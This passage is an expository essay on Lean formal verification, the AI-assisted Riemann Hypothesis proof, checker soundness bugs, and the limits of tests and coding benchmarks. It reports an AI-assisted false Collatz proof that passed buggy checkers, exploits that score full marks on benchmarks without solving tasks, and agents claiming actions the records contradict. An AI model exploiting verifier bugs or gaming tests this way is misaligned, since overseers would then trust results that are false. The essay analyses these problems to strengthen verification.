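Lean's kernel, a small program that does the final checking, works out the type of the second line starting with its innermost terms. Since h has the type "p and q", h.right has the type q and h.left has the type p. And.intro builds a pair from its two arguments in order, so the whole expression has the type "q and p". This matches the type in the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If h.left came before h.right, the expression would have the type "p and q", and the kernel would reject it. Some checks also involve calculation. To accept 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel reduces both sides and confirms that they come to the same number.

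Mathematicians rarely write long proofs in this explicit form. They use tactics, commands that search for a proof of a step or fill in routine details. A tactic may have bugs and a language model may write nonsense, but the kernel still has to check the explicit expression that results.

### What still has to be trusted

If Lean's kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. Anyone who relies on the result is therefore trusting the axioms, the kernel, the definitions and the statement.

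Most of Mathlib rests on three axioms. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that has one. When things are sorted into classes by a relation, the third makes the classes of any two related things equal. A dishonest or careless producer could add the desired theorem as an axiom, or leave a step as `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. Both are easy to find because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

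Errors in the kernel are more serious than their rarity suggests, because a single bug that lets someone prove False lets them prove anything.

The kernel also cannot check whether a definition matches its name. If someone defines "prime" to mean "odd", the kernel will accept a proof that 9 is prime. People have to read the definitions and the statement, even if they never look at the proof.

### Seventeen million lines

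The largest test of this arrangement so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1 and extends to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, the conjecture would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

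Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines of code without a single comment, and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Four more theorems cover the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof, based on four criteria. The criteria came from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the announcement on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The post was a response to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code.

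The first criterion is that the formal statement is right. Alpöge used the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is none of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because a Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns ζ(1) a value even though the zeta function is undefined there. Whether the rest of the statement is correct depends on whether Mathlib defines ζ correctly. Experts have read the definition, and there is also indirect evidence that it is right. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib and also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably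 have obstructed that proof.

Stronger evidence came after the release, when, Maier reports, volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 is less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577. Anyone who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this statement instead, because it involves only divisors and logarithms.

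The second criterion is that the code compiles, which takes a large computer. The Xena blogger had earlier tried to compile a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic, ran out of memory, and declined to make any claim about it until the company lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling Lean code also runs parts of it, and unknown code could delete files, so a careful checker compiles it in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's archive and obtained the same exported proof.

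The third criterion is that the code proves the statement people think it proves. In 17 million lines of code, a file could give a familiar name to a different definition. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis, imports only Mathlib, and leaves the proof as `sorry`. Two independent tools, Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library has the same statement.

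The last criterion is that the proof is valid. To prevent any code hidden in the Lean files from interfering, volunteers exported the proof as plain data, about 62 gigabytes uncompressed, and ran several independent checkers on it. Much of the detail comes from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a public record kept by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland.

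| Checker | What it is | Result on the original proof |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's own checker | Accepted all 175,187 modules one by one; no verdict on the full export by the morning of 22 November |
| nanoda | Independent checker in the language Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Checker in Lean, partly copied from the official kernel's design | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
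| con-leche | Checker in Lean, with a proof that it is consistent | Accepted the export in a little over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | An older version could not handle one type in the proof; accepted by 22 November |

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but according to Maier, that check was still running the next morning. The kernel had already accepted every compiled module, so only the repeat check on the inert copy was unfinished.

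### Bugs in the checkers

On 25 July 2026, four months before the announcement, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains how this happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a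 proof of False. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short example and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

Exporting the proof would not have helped, because the bug worked even against Comparator, according to the Lean (2026) release notes. The bug was therefore worse than a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that the developers fixed on 22 July. According to Lean (2026), exploiting Hulin's bug required code running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat already existed.

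The usual argument for running several checkers is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. *Lean4Lean* (2024) supports this by noting that tests mostly catch frequent errors, while soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought of the error. Someone writing a second checker from scratch may think of it. But lean4lean copied its handling of the affected types from the official kernel and had the same bug.

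Nanoda checked the position that the official kernel skipped, but the week-old version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. The expression that the false proof put in that position triggered this bug, so nanoda wrongly accepted it. Nanoda's developer had fixed the bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report.

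Lawrence Paulson, a long-standing developer of proof assistants, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares storing whole proofs for later rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare has broken down too. De Moura replies that the proof needed two distinct bugs to get past both programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

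Both points are fair, and the case shows why independent errors are less protection than they seem. If two checkers each have one obscure bug, an honest mistake in a proof will almost never trigger both. But a producer looking for a proof both checkers accept can deliberately combine the two bugs, as happened with the Collatz proof. Users are then protected only as long as nobody knows of unfixed bugs in all the checkers they run.

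It is unclear how likely AI systems are to do this unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But he reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and says this is why he set out to build a better checker.

His first attempt was a checker that justified each step in set theory as it went. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. Con-leche instead relies on one proof about the checker that covers everything it will ever accept. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that all of it can be interpreted as true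 statements about sets. False has no such interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

This removes programming mistakes in the checker as a source of error and also answers doubts about Lean's logic. Three narrower risks remain. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad consistency proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might also have bugs. To address the compiler risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust checker, con-ron, with a formal proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug would have to exist in both languages' compilers to affect both checkers.

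### What the proof left open

Alpöge's proof could be checked before anyone understood it. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. On 22 November, Maier said that no one, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

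*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a much shorter Lean proof that Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted on 25 November. It proves the same five theorems, and its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran Comparator on the compact edition with six kernels, including the official one, and all six accepted it after five hours. Verification of the theorem therefore no longer depends on the unfinished run of the longer proof.

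Explaining the proof is slower. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI models, was a 265-page working draft on 22 November. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses stated in classical language. The draft doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, and it takes some of its inputs from the Lean code. A reader could therefore follow the outline but would need Lean for the central step.

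Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it, whereas Con-leche checked Alpöge's 17 million lines in minutes. But if Masullo's draft is correct, a mathematician who finishes it will know why the hypothesis is true.

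The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute therefore cannot award the prize before late 2028, no matter how many proof-checking kernels accept the proof.

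### When the statement is wrong

The Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because experts had settled the formal statement before anyone had a proof. In most work with AI systems, someone has to write a specification for the task at hand, and if that specification is wrong or incomplete, a proof that the output meets it guarantees less.

Take the sorting program again, and suppose that its specification requires only that the output is in order. The following Lean code meets it:

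```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program discards its input and returns an empty list. An empty list is in order because it has no two numbers that could be out of order, so the kernel accepts the proof. No proof checker could catch this problem, because the theorem is true.

The permutation requirement excludes this program. For plain numbers, the two conditions together fully determine the output, because any list of numbers has exactly one sorted arrangement. But if a shop sorts its orders by date, several orders may share a date, and many arrangements then meet the specification. Keeping orders from the same day in their original sequence requires a third condition.

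Mathematical statements go wrong in similar ways. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean also defines any number divided by zero as zero, and 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers. Someone who forgets these conventions when translating ordinary mathematics into Lean can easily change its meaning.

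This version of Fermat's theorem is harmless in practice because it is false, so nobody can prove it, and sooner or later someone will ask why. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous because the incorrect statement can be proved.

In late 2025, for example, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns any set of bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

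In the version that Aristotle solved, d⁰ = 1 counts as a power, which makes the proof short. Suppose the powers of all the bases are listed in increasing order, and a is the next one to add. For each base d, the powers already on the list are 1, d, d², ..., d^(m−1), which add up to (d^m − 1)/(d − 1). The next power of that base, d^m, is at least a, so this sum is at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). Adding over all the bases gives at least a − 1. So if the powers before a can make every number up to their total, including a extends the range without leaving a gap. Since the list starts with 1, repeating this step covers every positive whole number.

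The harder version excludes 1 from the available powers and requires that the bases have no common factor. The argument then fails at the start because, with bases 3, 4 and 7, the available powers begin 3, 4, 7, 9, and no combination makes 5 or 6. Aristotle's proof did not settle this version. Erdős had posed the looser form in print, so the formal statement matched a published text but did not capture the harder question.

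Searching for proofs on a large scale makes such cases more common among the successes. Suppose that researchers formalise 1,000 open problems and that 20 of them are accidentally easy. If an AI system proves 90% of the easy ones and 1% of the others, it will report about 28 solutions, 18 of them to problems nobody meant to pose. The kernel will have made no mistakes, and only someone who reads the statements of the solved problems can tell the 18 from the rest.

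Reading the statement can be a large job. The Xena post describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions because Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

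That author says the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but almost none against mistakes that make it weak. If a definition had left out one of the groups that belong on the list, the theorem would be false and would have no proof. But if a definition were too broad and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would only become easier to prove.

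A simpler problem is that the code may not state the main theorem. Xena estimates that this is true of about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every headline result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could assume that it did.

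In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a response to the release, seven Lean experts support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn against haste, because they expect a careless effort to do lasting damage (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). Formal proof's reliance on definitions is one reason to agree with them. A faulty definition in a shared library affects every later theorem that uses it, and the kernel will accept them all, whereas a faulty proof harms one theorem and the kernel will usually reject it.

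### Verified programs

In Lean, people can write a program and prove theorems about it in the same language, so the methods that verify mathematics also apply to software. Longer efforts by AI agents, such as con-leche and lean-zip, have gone well beyond the low success rate in Lean that Zhao and colleagues found. According to *log who watches the watchers*, ten agents working on their own built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct.

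De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk from May, shows one of the main theorems about lean-zip. In ordinary notation, for any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte) and any compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This is a strong guarantee because it covers every possible file up to the size limit. But a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy the equation, while saving no space. The theorem also applies only to decompressing files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. On its own, it doesn't establish what the decompressor does with a damaged file or one that an attacker has designed to crash it.

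More theorems could cover some of these cases, and tests can cover others. Lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence that it behaves like the original.

### Formal guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

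One can write the aim as follows. Let W be the set of ways the world might work that the model allows for. The verifier should show that:

for every w in W, the probability that the system violates the safety specification is at most ε

The limit ε may be zero, as in an ordinary proof, but the proposal also allows probabilistic guarantees. The argument that the system is safe depends on three premises: the real world behaves like some member of W, everything the specification permits is acceptable, and the certificate is valid.

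Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. It covers 0.2 metres while reacting and at most 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres while braking. From these premises, a verifier can prove that the robot will never hit a stationary obstacle if it always starts reacting at least 0.7 metres away. If spilled water limits its braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but the robot will hit an obstacle 0.7 metres away because the world model left out wet floors.

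The specification can permit harm even when the world model is right. For example, "never hit an obstacle" allows the robot to block a fire exit. Adding a rule about exits fixes that problem, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a robot can cause harm. The list would be far longer for a general-purpose AI system that gives advice or writes software.

Andrew Dickson argues against the broader goals of such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post on LessWrong. He says that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as well as those symbols describe it. This is a minor problem for proofs about programs, because people designed the programming language and wrote down its rules, but he thinks it is decisive for the dangers that people fear most from AI. Proving that a DNA sequence could never contribute to a pandemic, for example,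 would require a model of human biology that nobody has and measurements that nobody can make.

Defenders of the approach reply that they never promised certainty about the physical world. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using incomplete models, and they allow for the gaps with safety margins. A world model can be deliberately pessimistic, covering more possibilities than will ever occur. The robot's designers could assume that every floor is wet and require 2.2 metres of clearance everywhere. The system can also check for observations that contradict its model and switch to a simple fallback, such as stopping. Critics can also examine the model's assumptions because they are written down, whereas the assumptions behind test results are often unstated.

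The reply is convincing for narrow systems but much weaker for general ones. Pessimistic assumptions can rule out useful behaviour. A robot that needs 2.2 metres of clearance may be useless in a crowded warehouse, and a model that allowed for everything a person might do with a piece of advice would rule out all advice. A better verifier can also help only so much. If ε is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the overall risk could be as high as about 1%, and reducing ε to zero would barely change it.

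The advances of 2026 were mainly in the verifier. AI systems wrote proofs too large for any human team to have attempted, and checkers that had themselves been proved correct accepted them. This makes it more realistic to demand a formal proof for properties that exist entirely inside a computer, such as whether a program can read a particular file, use more than its share of memory, or send data over a network. People can state such properties exactly, although the guarantee still depends on the hardware and on a correct description of the system. Whether leaked data would hurt anyone depends on facts about people, which Lean has no library of definitions to describe.

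## Testing: what a passed test shows

Few programs come with a proof of correctness, so developers mostly rely on tests. A test suite checks a sample of the program's behaviour, so what a pass shows depends on how many inputs it includes and how they were chosen.

### A test suite as a sample

Suppose a program fails on a share q of the inputs that users will give it, and a tester draws n inputs independently and at random from that same population. Each test has a probability of 1 − q of missing the fault, so:

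probability of passing all n tests = (1 − q)^n

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests. As a rule of thumb, n passes in a row make a failure rate above 3/n implausible. Showing that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million therefore takes about three million tests, all of them passed.

The 5% is the probability that a program that fails on 1% of inputs passes all 300 tests. It does not measure how likely a program is to be faulty after it passes. If a model writes 1,000 programs with that failure rate, about 49 will pass, and all 49 are faulty. Anyone who picks a passing program out of a large batch should test it again on new inputs.

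Everyday test suites rarely meet the conditions for this bound. With only 10 tests, a program that fails on 1% of inputs passes them all 90% of the time. People also tend to pick tests by hand, which can be better or worse than choosing at random. An experienced tester tries an empty list or a list of repeated numbers because programs often fail there, and random testing would almost never have produced the arrangement of 67 million elements that crashes TimSort. But hand-picked tests can all miss the same kind of error. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that had to return the positive numbers from a list but wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers, so more tests of the same kind would not have caught the error.

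If the producer knows the tests, the bound no longer holds. A program that looks up the expected answers in a table passes every test but can fail on every other input. This can happen without dishonesty, because a programmer or training process that keeps adjusting code until the tests pass is fitting the code to those tests. The pass then shows less about other inputs.

### Unit tests, properties, answer keys and measurements

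A unit test pairs one input with one expected result. A test of a sorting function, for example, might pair the input 3, 1, 2 with the result 1, 2, 3. Someone has to know the right result in advance, which limits how many such tests people write.

Property-based testing doesn't require anyone to work out the correct outputs. The tester states a property that every output must have, and a computer generates random inputs and checks the property each time. For a sorting program, the property is that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input. A computer can check this on 100,000 random lists. The sampling bound then applies, but only to lists like the generated ones. The tester also has to state the whole property, because a program that always returns an empty list would pass all 100,000 tests if they checked only the order.

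A lucky guess can pass a test graded against an answer key. A random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right 25% of the time. A right answer can also fail if it is in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2.

Some tests produce a measurement, such as running time, instead of a pass or a fail. Running time lets a search rank programs, but it varies between machines and runs, so someone has to choose a tolerance. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, a program had to finish each test within one second or four times the reference program's time, whichever was longer. One program passed the basic tests and then ran out of time on larger inputs. A speed measurement also needs a correctness test, because a sorting program that always returns an empty list would be very fast but wrong.

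### Drawing again until something passes

The share of accepted outputs that are right depends on how often the test accepts wrong outputs, how often it rejects right ones, and what share of all the model's outputs are right. If a test accepts 5% of wrong programs and never rejects a right one, and 10% of the model's programs are right, then 69% of the accepted programs are right. If only 0.1% of the model's programs are right, the share of accepted programs that are right falls to 2%.

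An obvious response to a low success rate is to keep drawing new programs until one passes. Each attempt is right and accepted, wrong and accepted, or rejected. After a rejection, the next attempt faces the same odds as the last, so the first program to pass has the same 69% or 2% chance of being right, no matter how many failures came before it. More attempts only make it more likely that something passes:

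| Attempts | p = 10%: something passes | p = 10%: the returned program is right | p = 0.1%: something passes | p = 0.1%: the returned program is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 79% | 55% | 41% | 0.8% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 69% | 99.5% | 2% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the probability of returning a right answer within N attempts. It is the share of passing outputs that are right, multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the probability that a single attempt passes. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so more attempts can raise the probability only up to the share of passing outputs that are right.

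Rejecting correct programs also lowers the ceiling, unless the test never accepts an incorrect one. If the test in the example also rejected half of all correct programs, the share of accepted programs that are correct would fall from 69% to 53%. A better model or better tests can raise the ceiling. If the test accepted only 0.5% of incorrect programs instead of 5%, and rejected no correct ones, the ceiling would rise from 69% to 96%.

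Headline results on repeated sampling can hide this limit because they often report coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, which keeps rising with more attempts. But as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out, picking out the right attempt requires a sound verifier, and most domains don't have one.

In practice, tasks differ in difficulty, so allowing more attempts can lower the share of accepted programs that are right. Suppose a model is right half the time on 50 easy tasks and 0.1% of the time on 50 hard ones, and the test accepts 5% of wrong programs. With one attempt per task, the test accepts about 25 right programs and 4 wrong ones. If the model retries each task until a program passes, the test accepts about 49 right programs and 51 wrong ones. Programs for the easy tasks pass early, and most programs that pass later are wrong answers to hard tasks.

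### Experiments on the ceiling

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured how often programs that pass their tests are still wrong, using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and judged correctness with much larger test suites that other researchers had added later. They drew at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts at passing the original tests would still be right less often than GPT-4o, then a leading model, on its first try.

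They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. When the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

Those models are out of date, and a minority of exercises with poor tests produced much of the effect, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current systems. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model and any imperfect test.

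In Iyengar's later analysis, the share of wrong programs that pass on HumanEval (the false-accept rate a) rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Weaker models' passing programs can still be wrong more often, as the earlier finding showed, because weaker models write more wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 97% of its passing programs are then right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 88%. The strong model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, so an error rate for the tests measured on one model's programs can be badly wrong for another's.

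Iyengar found the same pattern on MBPP, but this is not an independent replication because the HumanEval and MBPP data came from the 2024 study. CodeContests, a set of competition problems, provides better evidence. He ran 80,403 programs for these problems against both the public tests and the full test set, and stronger models' wrong programs again passed the public tests more often. But few wrong programs passed them, and the main limit on success was that no model ever solved most of the problems. Better tests would help little in such cases.

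Because of this ceiling, once a program passes the tests, drawing more programs for the same task cannot make the returned program more likely to be right, so the remaining sampling budget is better used on unsolved tasks. In simulations on CodeContests, doing this raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points.

### Tests that reject right answers

These formulas need the tests' error rates, which audits of coding benchmarks show are hard to determine. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and the text of an issue, and writes a patch, a change to the code. The patch must pass tests the model doesn't see, both those that came with the developers' own fix and older ones that check that nothing else has broken.

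Developers wrote the new tests to confirm one particular fix, so a different but equally good fix can fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the library scikit-learn. The issue reports that a setting called `copy` has no effect. To pass the tests, a patch must produce a warning with the exact wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

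OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and had three of them label each task. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all. The figures are high partly because one severe label was enough to discard a task. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

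In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of these 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. In one case, the tests import a function that the description never names, so a working patch without that function fails immediately. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour beyond the description. For example, one description covers a single mathematical bug, but the tests come from a fix for three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI's summary describes the whole 59.4% as tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the first two groups, which total 54.3%.

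The rate of faulty tasks across the whole benchmark is lower, because reviewers looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, where overly strict tests would be more common. If the other 362 tasks have no faults, the faulty ones make up about 16% of the full 500, still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated.

When a test rejects nearly every reasonable solution, a pass may mainly be evidence that the model has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

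OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that one too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. If that is right, models must have passed some broken tasks, which account for at least 10 points of the 80.3%. The models may have guessed or remembered hidden requirements, or the tests may have been too lenient.

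### Tests that accept wrong answers

Tests can make a model look less capable than it is if they are too strict, or more capable if they are too lenient. Lenient tests are harder to notice because nobody investigates a task that seems solved. OpenAI's February audit was unlikely to find them because it started from failures. In the 2024 screening, developers were asked whether tests would reject valid solutions, but had only a free-text field for reporting tests that were too easy to pass. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that Yu and colleagues later found tests that accepted wrong patches in 26 of the 500 screened tasks. That is a minimum, because it counts only tasks where somebody produced such a patch.

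Reviewers also disagree more about lenient tests. In the July audit, the agents identified low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 4.1% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the engineers did so in 9.4%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews.

A more direct method is to take a right answer, damage it, and see whether it still passes. Zhang and colleagues did this with DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote its tests by hand to accept any valid solution. They removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. (Some of the removed blocks may have been unnecessary, so the figure could overstate the problem.)

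They found worse faults in other benchmarks. In Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, one statistics check accepts a solution that replaces patients' survival times with random numbers. In τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and bank customers, doing nothing earns full marks on 23 of the 146 tasks they examined. Even a strict test can be bypassed if the submission can alter the environment in which the test runs. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that used a patch in this way to score 100% on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without solving any task.

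### Passing the tests and being worth merging

A project may not want a patch even if it is correct. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, or "merges". The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

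The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% became a score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainer scores were on average 24 percentage points below test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

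Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The tests were not designed to measure those qualities, so these rejections show a specification gap. Other patches were false accepts in the ordinary sense because they broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the issue.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches, by showing maintainers 31 failed patches for 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. This result looks much better than that of OpenAI's audit, but 27 issues are too few to be conclusive, and whether a maintainer would merge a patch is a stricter standard than whether it works.

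These results do not show that AI systems cannot write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR found only weak evidence that scores from maintainers were rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

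### Tests that a model writes

Writing and checking tests by hand is slow, and most real tasks come without them. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to have a language model write them. The model receives the task and its starting files, but no solution or attempts at the task. Veritas gives an ordinary coding agent a list of the evidence that the finished verifier will receive, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law, and nine principles for writing checks, such as testing outcomes instead of implementation details. It also requires the verifier to rely on records over claims where both are available, because an agent being tested can write that it has cancelled a booking when the database shows that it hasn't.

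To evaluate the generated verifiers, they needed outputs whose correctness they already knew. They used reference solutions, empty attempts and damaged solutions (on τ²-bench, real agent runs, some with a step removed), and took the benchmark's official verdicts as the standard. Since official tests can be wrong, they first excluded tasks where those tests rejected the reference solution or failed other checks. They then measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

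κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If each side gives a pass in half of its verdicts, the two would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives κ = 0.8. A verifier that returned no verdict was counted as wrong.

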